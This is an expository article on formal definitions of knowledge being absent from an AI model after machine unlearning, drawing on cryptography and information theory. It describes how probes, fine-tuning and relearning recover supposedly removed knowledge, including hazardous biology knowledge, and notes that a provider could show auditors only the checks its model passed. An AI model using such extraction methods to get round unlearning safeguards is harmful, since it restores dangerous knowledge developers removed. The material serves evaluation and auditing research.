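# Formal definitions of knowledge being absent from an AI model, relative to who tries to extract it

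## What a definition of absent knowledge has to specify

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and in doing so it picks up much of what its training text contains, from facts about private people to methods for making things. Developers sometimes want to remove part of this knowledge, because a person has asked them to delete personal data, for example, or because a safety team worries that the model could help someone build a weapon. *Machine unlearning* commonly refers to methods that alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. A developer who uses such a method may then claim that the knowledge is no longer in the model. Formal definitions of absence try to give that claim an exact meaning, drawing mostly on information theory and cryptography.

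The claim "this model no longer knows how to make a bomb" is neither true nor false until five things in it are specified.

One thing a definition has to specify is the *target*, the knowledge said to be absent. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether forgetting bomb-making means losing only the step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. The same problem arises with simple facts. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? A formal definition settles this by stipulating that the target is a random variable, a fixed set of questions or a task with a scoring rule, and that nothing else counts. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used an unusually well defined target. He invented 156 people, gave each a birth city from a list of twelve, taught two small language models the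 cities of 108 of them, and then tried to make the models forget the cities of 48.

The claim also leaves out what kind of access people have to the model. People with *black-box* access can only send queries and read the outputs, while those with *white-box* access have the weights and can therefore also see the model's *representations*, the vectors of internal activations it computes for an input. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most published evaluations of unlearning assume black-box access, which understates the threat in most real deployments.

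People with the same access to a model can use it in different ways. An *extractor* is any procedure that tries to recover the target, and a definition's *extractor class* is the set of extractors it covers. The unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) held up against four kinds of black-box attack, including rephrased questions and automatically optimised prompt suffixes. It did worse when the attacker could fine-tune the model (train it further) on the data it was supposed to forget. The claim that the method resists extraction is therefore true for the class of black-box attacks but doubtful for a class that includes fine-tuning.

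The fine-tuning result has a weakness. An attacker who holds the original data may be teaching the model afresh. Telling recovery from teaching requires a *baseline*, which is how well the same extractor would do on a model that never had the target. Sometimes the baseline is chance, which for twelve equally common cities is 1 in 12, or 8.3 percent. Otherwise it is the score on a *reference model*, usually one trained without the relevant data. The two baselines can give different results. Kaleem's unlearned models rated the forgotten city far less probable than a never-taught model did. For GPT-2 Small, the average log-probability of the right city was −9.0 in the never-taught model and −33 and −36 in two unlearned ones. Roughly two thirds of that drop was general damage, since it also occurred for people no model had been trained on, but the rest was specific to the forgotten facts. Such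 a model passes a test that only counts right answers, but an attacker could look for the answer that is suspiciously unlikely.

Finally, the definition has to set a *tolerated error*, because no real model will match the baseline exactly. This means stating how far above the baseline an extractor may get, and whether the limit applies on average or to every item. A model that recites one home address in a thousand leaks very little on average, but it still exposes the person who lives there.

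With all five in place, the claim takes roughly this form. For a target $T$, a model $M$ reached through the stated access, an extractor class $\mathcal{C}$, a baseline $b$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[E \text{ recovers } T \text{ from } M] \;\le\; b + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } E \in \mathcal{C}.$$

When the baseline comes from a reference model, $b$ may differ from one extractor to the next. For example, one could claim that no linear classifier reading the last layer's activations names these 48 birth cities with accuracy more than two percentage points above what it achieves on a model that was never taught them. That claim is either true or false, and it is much narrower than the announcement it replaces.

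### Suppression and removal

The gap between the announcement and the narrow claim matters because a model can stop showing knowledge that it still holds. This is called *suppression*, as opposed to *removal*, where the model no longer holds the knowledge. For example, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked a model what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning, the model answered 2004 instead of the correct year, 2005. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small predictor that reads a target from a model's representations, on one of the last layers, and it produced 2005.

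A single correct year could be a lucky guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes on four fifths of the question-and-answer pairs the models were meant to forget, and tested the probes on the rest. On a benchmark of news articles, several unlearned models reproduced almost no text verbatim in their output, but the probes recovered a good deal of it from earlier layers.

Kaleem also built models in which the knowledge was certain to be suppressed. He took a model that had learned the birth cities, froze its lower layers and ran an unlearning method on the upper ones. This left the activations in the lower layers unchanged, so whatever they encoded was still there. He compared these models with never-taught ones by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item from one model gets a higher score than one from the other; 0.5 is chance. Asking questions gave 0.51 to 0.58, while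 linear probes on the last layer gave 0.81 to 0.89. The models were small (124 and 596 million parameters) and the facts were one word long, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems. The failure of questioning is harder to attribute to model size, because the knowledge was present by construction.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" and "suppression" differently. Removal means taking away the effect of particular training data on the model, and suppression means limiting what the model outputs. Removal in this sense does not guarantee absence, because a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman may still be able to draw something that looks like him.

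### Knowledge as what an extractor can obtain

Cryptographers faced the same problem forty years ago, when they tried to define what it means for a machine to know something. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) held that knowledge is "relative to a specific model of computation with specified computing resources". They argued that a string of random bits carries information but no knowledge, because the recipient could have produced it by tossing coins. In their example, a reporter is deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversation beforehand, with the same probabilities, he would gain no knowledge by calling.

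Their paper gave the intuition for a *proof of knowledge*, a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that it has some secret, but no formal definition. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, supplied one after finding the commonly cited attempts inadequate. Let $x$ be the public input and $p(x)$ the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. Let $\kappa(x)$, the *knowledge error*, be the probability of convincing it without knowing the secret. The definition requires a single extractor that works for every prover. It receives $x$ and may query the prover, and whenever $p(x) > \kappa(x)$ it must output a valid secret within an expected number of steps of at most

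$$\frac{|x|^{c}}{p(x)-\kappa(x)},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the input and $c$ a constant. The more reliably the prover convinces, the faster the secret has to come out.

Their standard example uses two graphs, $G_1$ and $G_2$, that are the same network with the points relabelled, and the secret is the relabelling. The prover sends a freshly scrambled copy of $G_1$, and the verifier picks one of the graphs at random and asks how the copy matches it. A prover without the secret can prepare for only one of the questions and so succeeds half the time, which makes the knowledge error 1/2. Unlike an honest verifier, an extractor can ask both questions about the same scrambled copy and combine the answers to get the secret. The extractor may use the machine in ways that no ordinary user would, and what it obtains still counts as the machine's knowledge. Cryptographers still use this definition.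 *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), for example, adopts an adapted form of it.

A machine has the knowledge if *some* efficient extractor can get it out, so it lacks the knowledge relative to a class of extractors if *every* extractor in that class fails. Testing extractors can therefore refute a claim of absence with a single success, but cannot prove the claim, however many fail.

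The extractor must also not already contain the answer. A program with the twelve cities and the right names written into it would "extract" them even from a model that lacked them. Bellare and Goldreich kept the prover's private input away from their extractor. In work on language models, the baseline and careful data splits together guard against this problem. Kaleem, for example, scored each invented person only with probes that had not been trained on any prompt about that person.

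### Measuring what gets through

Four quantities recur in the definitions of absence. Suppose that, before training, a computer draws a fictional person's birth city at random from the twelve. The *entropy* of the target $T$ measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t \Pr[T=t]\,\log_2 \Pr[T=t].$$

For twelve equally likely cities this is $\log_2 12$, about 3.58 bits. *Mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once someone has seen something else, such as a representation $R$:

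$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The mutual information between $R$ and $T$ is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent, as they are when no information about the drawn city reached the model. Mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to read $T$ out of $R$, but a variant called V-information counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used mutual information to explain how suppression is possible. The last step of a language model turns the final representation into one score per word, and only the differences between scores affect the output. If moving the representation in some direction raises all scores equally, the output doesn't change. They proved, assuming Gaussian noise along that direction, that a model can store an arbitrarily large amount of information there while its output contains none of it.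 Their lower bound is informative only for targets that vary continuously. For discrete targets, such as a birth city or a year, the bound is zero, although the mechanism works equally well.

The other two quantities compare a model with a reference. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, imagined a judge who receives a sample from one of two sources, $X$ or $Y$, and has to declare which. For a judge $D$ that outputs 0 or 1, the *distinguishing advantage* is

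$$\mathrm{Adv}_D(X,Y) = \bigl|\Pr[D(X)=1] - \Pr[D(Y)=1]\bigr|.$$

Here $X$ could be what an extractor sees of the unlearned model and $Y$ what it would see of the reference. $X$ and $Y$ are *statistically* indistinguishable if the advantage is negligible even for a judge with unlimited time and a moderate number of samples. They are *computationally* indistinguishable if the advantage is negligible for judges whose time is also limited.

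A related condition comes from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. $X$ and $Y$ are *(ε,δ)-indistinguishable* if, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[X\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an event that has a 1 percent chance under one source has at most about a 1.1 percent chance under the other. When $\varepsilon = 0$ the condition limits every judge's advantage to $\delta$. Since $S$ can be any set whatever, the judges include those that no real computer could run.

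Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for closeness to one particular reference. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, $\Theta'$ the unlearned model and $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ a model trained from scratch on everything except $F$. Training involves chance, so each of these has a probability distribution, written $\mathcal{L}$. Unlearning succeeds up to a tolerance $\tau$ if

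$$\mathrm{Dist}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\bigr)\le\tau.$$

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same distribution as a model retrained without the removed data. Researchers often call this retraining the "gold standard". Approximate definitions allow some distance between the two distributions, which may be measured on weights or behaviour. (ε,δ)-indistinguishability is a popular way to limit that distance.

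The retraining standard defines absent knowledge only if the retrained model lacks the target. This holds by construction for invented people, but may well fail for bomb chemistry, which a model can piece together from other sources. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model *should* still give information that occurs elsewhere in the permitted data. The standard concerns the influence of a dataset. It also counts overshooting as failure, so Kaleem's models, which give birth cities oddly low probabilities, would not meet a strict version of it.

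### Why a class and not a list of tests

In practice, claims of absence mostly rest on a list of failed attacks. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports four failed attacks, including one that supplied the start of the answer for the model to complete. From these and a forced-choice test, the paper concludes that "there is no intact knowledge left for elicitation to uncover". That conclusion does not follow, because the results cover only the methods tried, and fine-tuning or a probe might have succeeded.

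Adding better tests to the list has limited value because good tests can contradict each other. Kaleem first confirmed that probes and relearning speed could both reveal knowledge he had deliberately suppressed in models, then applied both tests to ordinary unlearning methods. On the larger model, probes did little or no better on the unlearned models than on a never-taught one. But relearning suggested that some knowledge remained. When he retrained the unlearned models on half of the forgotten people, their accuracy on the other half rose more than a never-taught model's did. The retraining data did not contain the other half's cities, so the models cannot have learned them from it. The effect was clear for one method (AUROC 0.82) and modest for the other (0.58 to 0.61), with a single never-taught model for comparison.

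A successful test is more informative than a failed one. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) states the usual view that a working probe gives a lower bound on what a representation carries, if its accuracy is compared with a suitable null result. A failed probe gives no upper bound. Whoever chooses the tests can also determine the verdict. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that a provider could show an auditor only the checks that its model passed.

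Tests with honest verifiers can miss a leak, no matter how many are run. In one protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, a verifier sends a list of numbers and the prover replies which of them are squares in a certain modular arithmetic. An honest verifier builds the list so that it already has the answers, and it learns nothing from the replies, however often the exchange is repeated. A dishonest one can include the number 42 and get an answer that no known fast method would have given it. For this reason, their definition of a *zero-knowledge* protocol, one that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement proved, sets a condition that must hold for every verifier that runs in polynomial time, including those that break the rules.

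An auditor would want the definition to say "for every extractor in this class", because that wording covers attacks that nobody has tried yet and prevents the developer from choosing which results to show. Experiments alone cannot establish such a claim. It requires a proof, and proofs are easier to find for classes of weak extractors. A theorem about all linear probes, for example, would not cover the text-generating probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues, which recovered hazardous biology knowledge from a model that had seemed to lack it when tested with linear probes.

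## Absence against an extractor with unlimited computation

The largest possible extractor class contains every procedure whatever, including those that would need more time than the universe has left. A claim of absence against this class would cover every prompt, probe and retraining run that anyone could invent. It takes only one equation to state. Let $T$ be the target and $W$ everything that the extractor sees, whether that is a set of answers or all the weights. The target is absent if

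$$I(T;W)=0.$$

Since $T$ and $W$ are then independent, so are $T$ and any guess that an extractor $E$ computes from $W$, which gives

$$\Pr[E(W)=T]=\sum_t \Pr[E(W)=t]\,\Pr[T=t]\;\le\;\max_t \Pr[T=t].$$

If a computer picked an invented person's birth city at random from twelve, no extractor can name the city correctly more than 1 time in 12 on average, however much computation it uses. By the *data processing inequality*, the result of any calculation on $W$, including fine-tuning the model on unrelated data, has no more mutual information with $T$ than $W$ does.

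The condition also excludes leaks like the one in Kaleem's models, which gave the forgotten cities suspiciously low probabilities. A model that rules out only one wrong city leaks $\log_2 12-\log_2 11$, about 0.13 bits. A model that always ranks the right city last leaks all 3.58 bits, because an extractor can pick the last city in the ranking.

A developer who cannot reach zero bits of information could promise at most $\varepsilon$ bits instead. By Pinsker's inequality, an extractor's probability of guessing correctly then exceeds that of the best blind guess by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon \ln 2/2}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 1.9 percentage points.

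### Facts with no randomness

The equation cannot distinguish models that contain a fixed fact from models that don't. The target "Paris" is a constant, so it has zero entropy and zero mutual information with anything. By this definition, the capital of France is absent from every model, including those that answer correctly when asked for it.

If we drop mutual information and simply require that no extractor outputs the target, the definition fails in the opposite direction. The class of extractors includes a program that prints "Paris" without looking at the model. This program succeeds even if the model's weights are random noise, so no model counts as lacking the capital of France. The same *hardwired-extractor problem* arises for any fixed string, however secret, because some program contains it, even if nobody knows which one. Using a long list of questions as the target doesn't help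 much. The answer key to 1,000 questions with four options each takes up 2,000 bits, which fits in a short program.

Drawing the target at random solves the problem, provided that the extractor is chosen before the draw. A program written in advance can list a city for every invented person, but it will be right only about one time in twelve. This is a good reason to test unlearning on invented people.

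When the target is a real fact, we could treat it as random from the point of view of someone who does not know it. The result then depends on whose point of view we choose. A chemist is much less uncertain than a layman about how to make a given compound, and an extractor with unlimited computation could in principle work out a good deal of chemistry from the laws of physics.

### What unlimited computation can work out

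For random targets, the difficulty is that mutual information ignores how hard a target is to compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since someone with infinite computation could decrypt them. The paper makes the same point about RSA, a widely used public-key encryption scheme. The plain text and the encrypted text determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict.

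Suppose a model's weights contain a random password encrypted with RSA, and the private key is not in the model. No known attack on an ordinary computer would recover the password in a reasonable time, but the mutual information between the weights and the password is as high as if the weights held it in plain text. The definition therefore counts the password as present, which is correct for an extractor with unlimited computation but misleading for one with limited computation. Cryptographic hiding needs separate treatment for this reason.

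Deleting every statement of the target from the training data may also leave the model's mutual information with the target unchanged. For example, the target could be a pair of randomly drawn primes, and the training data could contain only their product. Anyone can factor 391 into 17 and 23 by hand, but no known method on ordinary computers would factor the product of two 300-digit primes in a useful time. In both cases the product determines the primes, so a model that has memorised the product has the full mutual information with them.

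An extractor with unlimited computation can find a proof of any provable theorem without help from the model. It can list all possible texts in order of length, run each through a proof checker and stop at the first valid proof of the theorem. The baseline success rate with an empty model is therefore 1, so the claim that a model gives the extractor no advantage is true of every model, whatever the model contains.

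However, an extractor does not need unlimited computation to obtain knowledge that is absent from the training data. In October 2026, the internal model described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* produced results on 372 open problems, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results were full solutions. No training document contained those proofs, so no filter on training documents could have removed them.

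Knowledge can also imply part of a target. Suppose the twelve cities lie in four countries, three in each. A model that has lost a person's birth city but kept the country still leaks $\log_2 4 = 2$ of the 3.58 bits. In general, if the extractor can read some knowledge $K$ from the model, then

$$I(T;W)\;\ge\;I(T;K).$$

To reach zero, the developer also has to remove the country and the person's accent, school and football club, to the extent that these give information about the city.

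### Secrets that do stay secret

Some targets meet the definition in full. If a computer generates a 128-bit password uniformly at random, and neither the password nor anything that depends on it enters the training process, the trained model is independent of the password. No extractor can do better than a blind guess, which has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works or how clever the extractor is.

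The condition applies to the whole process, not only the training text. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a model without the secret, tests each version on the secret, and releases the one that does worst. The choice depends on the secret and can leak up to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. An unlearning method that takes the data to be forgotten as input carries a similar risk, because its output is computed from the target. Training from scratch on data independent of the target avoids this risk.

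A secret can even be stored in a model without breaking the condition. Number the twelve cities from 0 to 11, draw a key $K$ uniformly from the same numbers, independently of $T$, and store only

$$C=(T+K)\bmod 12.$$

If $C$ is 5, each of the twelve possible keys decrypts it to a different city, and all twelve are equally likely. An unlimited extractor can try every key, but it ends up with the same list of cities it started with. This cipher is a small *one-time pad*, which Claude Shannon proved in 1949 to be perfectly secret, so $I(T;C)=0$.

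The difference from RSA is that with a one-time pad, every possible message fits the encrypted text. This has a cost. The key must be random, secret and at least as long as the message, and nobody may use it twice. If one key encrypts two people's cities, subtracting one ciphertext from the other gives the difference between the two city numbers. That is 3.58 bits about the pair, although neither city on its own has leaked. Short keys fail more thoroughly. The encrypted text and the key together determine the message, so

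$$H(T\mid C)\le H(K).$$

An unlimited extractor that faces a megabyte of text encrypted with a 128-bit key is therefore missing at most 128 bits of it.

In the pad example, whether the city counts as absent also depends on what $W$ includes. Anyone who has both the key and the stored number can recover the city, so a proof that $I(T;C)=0$ does not protect against an extractor with side information such as the key.

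### The price of perfect erasure

Removing a target that is already mixed up with useful information can destroy some of that information, while leaving a secret out of the model from the start does not. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) derives the minimum loss for representations. The target is a concept $A$, such as the gender of the person a text describes. An *eraser* turns the original representation $X$ into a new representation $Z$ without being told the value of $A$. Erasure is perfect if $I(Z;A)=0$, and $I(Z;X)$ measures how much of the original is left.

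Their analysis assumes that $X$, $Z$ and $A$ each take finitely many values, and that $X$ has more possible values than $A$. It also assumes *disjoint supports*, meaning that no representation occurs in more than one concept group, so a representation always determines its group. Word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word, come close to this setting because a language has finitely many words.

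The limit follows from an identity that holds for any three random variables:

$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;A)+I(Z;X\mid A)-I(Z;A\mid X).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the eraser works from $X$ alone, so once $X$ is known, $Z$ adds nothing about $A$. What remains cannot exceed the uncertainty about $X$ within a concept group:

$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X\mid A)\le H(X\mid A).$$

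Since $H(X\mid A)=H(X)-I(X;A)$, perfect erasure always costs at least as many bits as the representation carried about the concept.

If a word is equally likely to be any of four male words (king, uncle, actor, monk) or four female words (queen, aunt, actress, nun), identifying it takes $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and gender accounts for one of them. Each gender has four equally likely words, so after gender is erased, at most $\log_2 4=2$ bits can remain. An eraser reaches this limit by giving the same code to king and queen, another to uncle and aunt, and so on. Each code is then equally likely to have come from a male or a female word, and no amount of computation can determine which.

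Pairing king with nun and monk with queen would score equally well, because mutual information measures how many bits survive but not whether they are the desired ones.

A developer may prefer to keep more and accept a leak. Let $\epsilon(u)$ be the smallest possible leak, $I(Z;A)$, among erasers that keep at least $u$ bits about $X$. Chowdhury and colleagues take the limits on it from earlier research on privacy:

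$$\max\{0,\;u-H(X\mid A)\}\;\le\;\epsilon(u)\;\le\;\frac{u\,I(A;X)}{H(X)}.$$

The lower limit is zero until $u$ reaches $H(X\mid A)$, then rises by one bit of leak for every further bit kept. The upper limit is a straight line from the origin that meets the lower limit where the eraser changes nothing. An eraser can always reduce the leak to the upper limit by passing on $X$ unchanged some of the time and a blank otherwise.

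In the example, suppose the eraser merges three pairs but leaves king and queen apart. It keeps 2.25 bits and leaks 0.25, which equals the lower limit and is below the upper limit of 0.75. This contradicts the paper's statement at one point that the upper limit is the minimum leak for partial erasure. The 0.25 bits is an average over all eight words, since the eraser leaves the gender of king and queen fully exposed and fully protects that of the other six.

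An eraser that always gives the same output for the same input can reach the limit of $H(X\mid A)$ only if the concept groups have the same number of possible representations, with matching probabilities. An eraser that uses randomness can sometimes reach it even when the groups don't match, although Chowdhury and colleagues hold that the limit is then out of reach. Suppose there are four male words and two female ones, queen and aunt. Each gender comes up half the time, and the words within a gender are equally likely. The eraser gives the male words codes 1 to 4, gives queen code 1 or 2 at random, and gives aunt code 3 or 4 at random. All four codes are then equally likely for both genders, so gender can't be inferred from the code. The eraser keeps 1.5 bits, which equals $H(X\mid A)$.

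### Erasure in real representations

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, with 10,000 three-dimensional representations sampled from each of two groups. When the groups had matching distributions, the method kept as much information as the limit allows and leaked nothing measurable about the concept. When the distributions differed, it still leaked nothing measurable but kept less than the limit. Two earlier methods that only block linear classifiers, INLP and LEACE, kept most of the information but leaked a lot about the concept. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, erased the concept well but lost much of the other information.

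They then removed gender from word embeddings, and religion (six groups) from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Their method leaked less than competing methods in both cases. These results are weaker evidence of absence than the theorem, because the true distributions are unknown for real data and the method had to estimate them from samples. They also measured the leak by training a classifier, which gives only a lower bound on it.

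Real representations also violate the assumption of disjoint supports. Saillenfest (2026) points out in *MUtE* that the groups overlap, so even the best predictor sometimes assigns a representation to the wrong group. His eraser must guess the group before transforming the representation, and he shows that wrong guesses prevent an exact match between the groups. An eraser that always gave the same output would still erase perfectly, but its output would be useless.

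How much useful information survives erasure depends heavily on the method. A common test uses short biographies, from which the eraser should remove gender while a classifier can still predict the person's profession. Saillenfest's method lowered profession accuracy from 80.0 to 70.2 percent, while FaRM and KRaM lowered it to 55.4 and 51.2 percent. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) derives the same optimum, $H(X\mid A)$, for representations built from the concept and an independent remainder. On representations from the language model BERT, its method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent while a gender classifier was right about 56 percent of the time, roughly chance on this dataset. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method, Obliviator, kept profession accuracy at 56 percent, or 61 percent when it had access to the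 profession labels.

The effect of erasure on task accuracy also depends on the model. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that on BERT, the best methods before Obliviator left the erased attribute predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. With representations from a larger DeepSeek model, and with the profession labels available, Obliviator erased gender while reducing profession accuracy only mildly. Akbari et al. take this as a sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world. This is compatible with the theorem. Perfect erasure always destroys at least $I(X;A)$ bits, but a representation may be organised so that the task does not depend on them.

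### When the target follows from what must stay

Simai and colleagues note that if the remainder is entangled with the concept, no method can completely erase the concept while completely preserving the remainder. Such entanglement is normal in a general-purpose model, because much of its knowledge follows from its other knowledge.

Suppose two people's birth cities are drawn independently from the twelve, and the target is whether they were born in the same city. A model can keep one person's city without revealing anything about the target, because the chance of a match is still 1 in 12. But a model that keeps both cities contains the answer, even if no training document compared the two people. To remove the answer, a developer has to degrade the model's information about at least one of the cities, although either city alone would be harmless.

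More generally, let $K$ be the knowledge that the developer wants the model to keep in a form the extractor can read. If $K$ determines a random target $T$, then $I(T;W)=H(T)$, and no unlearning method can reduce this mutual information while $K$ remains. Absence against an unlimited extractor is therefore attainable for a random password or an invented person's birth city, as long as the target is independent of everything the model keeps, but not for knowledge that a useful general model can derive. A model that retains a program's source code and the rules of its programming language, for instance, cannot lack knowledge of the program's security flaws in this sense, even if no one has found them.

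## Usable information: what a restricted predictor can learn

Nobody who attacks a model has unlimited computation, so a definition of absence can consider only the predictors that an extractor could actually use. Xu and colleagues built such a definition, called *V-information*, by replacing the best conceivable prediction of the target in mutual information with the best prediction from a chosen set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$.

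Let $Y$ be the target and $X$ what the predictor sees, such as a representation. A predictor $f$ takes $X$ and outputs a probability for each possible value of $Y$. It must also output probabilities when it sees nothing, written $\varnothing$. The set $\mathcal{V}$, called the *predictive family*, might contain all linear classifiers, or every version of a language model that fine-tuning could produce. A predictor's *surprise* at an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest average surprise that the family can achieve:

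$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr].$$

The *V-entropy* $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity with $\varnothing$ in place of $X$, and V-information is the difference between the two:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=\underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)}_{\text{blind}}-\underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)}_{\text{seeing }X}.$$

The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in *nats* with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A claim of absence would put an upper limit on $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)$. The extractor class is $\mathcal{V}$, and the baseline is the best prediction of $Y$ that a member of $\mathcal{V}$ can make without seeing $X$.

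Suppose a representation contains two random bits and the target is whether they differ. The bits determine the target, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no linear classifier can do better than a 50:50 forecast, so the V-information for linear classifiers is zero. A small neural network with one hidden layer can compute the target, so the V-information for a family of such networks is 1 bit.

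Xu and colleagues require a predictive family to satisfy a condition called *optional ignorance*. If any predictor in the family can output a forecast, the family must also contain a predictor that always outputs that forecast, with any input or none. Suppose a target is "yes" 90 percent of the time, and a family can output only 50:50 without input but can output 90:10 with any input. Pure noise would then seem to provide 0.53 bits about the target. If the family could output the base rate only without input, V-information could even be negative. Optional ignorance rules out both errors. Most neural networks satisfy it, because setting some weights to zero makes them ignore their input.

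Two familiar measures are special cases. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. The other case is $R^2$, the share of a numerical target's variance that a linear regression explains. Let each predictor output a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a linear function of $X$. With a suitable width, the surprise at an outcome is the squared error plus a constant. The best blind forecast is the mean, whose average squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, while the best regression has an average squared error of $(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Therefore

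$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

An $R^2$ of zero is thus a statement of absence relative to linear regression.

### Computation can create usable information

Encrypted messages have as much mutual information with an opponent's plans as the plain text does. V-information treats the two differently. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of ordinary language-processing functions and $t$ the decryption algorithm. Then

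$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X)\to Y)\;>\;I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)\;\approx\;0.$$

A calculation on $X$ can therefore increase V-information, which violates the data processing inequality. Decryption puts the plans into a form that the predictors can use, without adding any facts about them. Similarly, computing the absolute difference between the two bits lets a linear classifier predict the target perfectly, which raises the V-information from zero to one bit.

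This seriously weakens a claim of absence, because a low score does not limit what someone can extract by processing the data first. An attacker who applies $t$ and then a predictor $f$ from $\mathcal{V}$ is using a different family, made up of the functions $f(t(x))$. A developer could choose a family that includes such combinations for every $t$ an attacker might try, but these families soon become too large for anyone to find their best member.

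Xu and colleagues showed the effect on representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age. They trained the representations against one family of predictors and then attacked them with another. In one case, a two-layer neural network recovered the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857 from representations trained against predictors that compare each new item with stored examples. Across three datasets, each family of attackers usually extracted least from representations trained against that same family. An attacker may therefore need only a different family of predictors, not necessarily a larger one.

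Human readers and machines can also get different amounts of usable information from the same text. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings gave a language model 0.143 more bits of usable information about an AI agent's choices. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use.

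V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Predictors that rely on known fast methods can multiply two large primes, but they learn little about the primes from the product.

### Larger families and the blind guess

Adding predictors to a family cannot raise its entropies, because each entropy is a minimum over the family. But V-information is the difference between two of these entropies, so it may go up or down.

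Suppose again that the target is "yes" 90 percent of the time, and that $X$ reveals the answer. A small family of predictors can forecast only "99 percent yes" or "99 percent no", and can use $X$ to choose between them. Without $X$, its best forecast is "99 percent yes", which has an average surprise of 0.677 bits. Seeing $X$ lowers the surprise to 0.014 bits, so the V-information is about 0.66 bits. Adding a predictor that always forecasts "90 percent yes" lowers the surprise without $X$ to 0.469 bits. The surprise with $X$ stays the same, so the V-information drops to about 0.45 bits.

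The small family's score of 0.66 bits is higher than the mutual information of 0.469 bits because the family's predictions are poor when it has no input.

Neither problem occurs if every family can output the true base rates without seeing the input. In that case $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)=H(Y)$, so V-information cannot exceed mutual information, and a larger family never scores lower than a smaller one inside it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, make this assumption when they compare families. Standard neural classifiers meet it because their final step can produce any set of probabilities. An auditor should still check it, because without it a score of zero for a large family does not guarantee zero for the smaller families it contains.

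### What a trained predictor proves

In practice, researchers cannot try every network in a family. They train one predictor, $q$, and measure its average surprise on data it has not seen. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this surprise into a part that no predictor can avoid and a part due to the predictor's own errors:

$$H_q(Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X)\bigr)\bigr].$$

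The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecasts of $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative, so

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid X).$$

If the blind forecast matches the true base rates, the right-hand side is also a lower bound on the V-information of any family that contains $q$. A successful predictor therefore proves, up to sampling error, that usable information is present, but a failed one proves absence only if no predictor in the family does better. Otherwise, the representation may contain information about the target that this predictor failed to extract.

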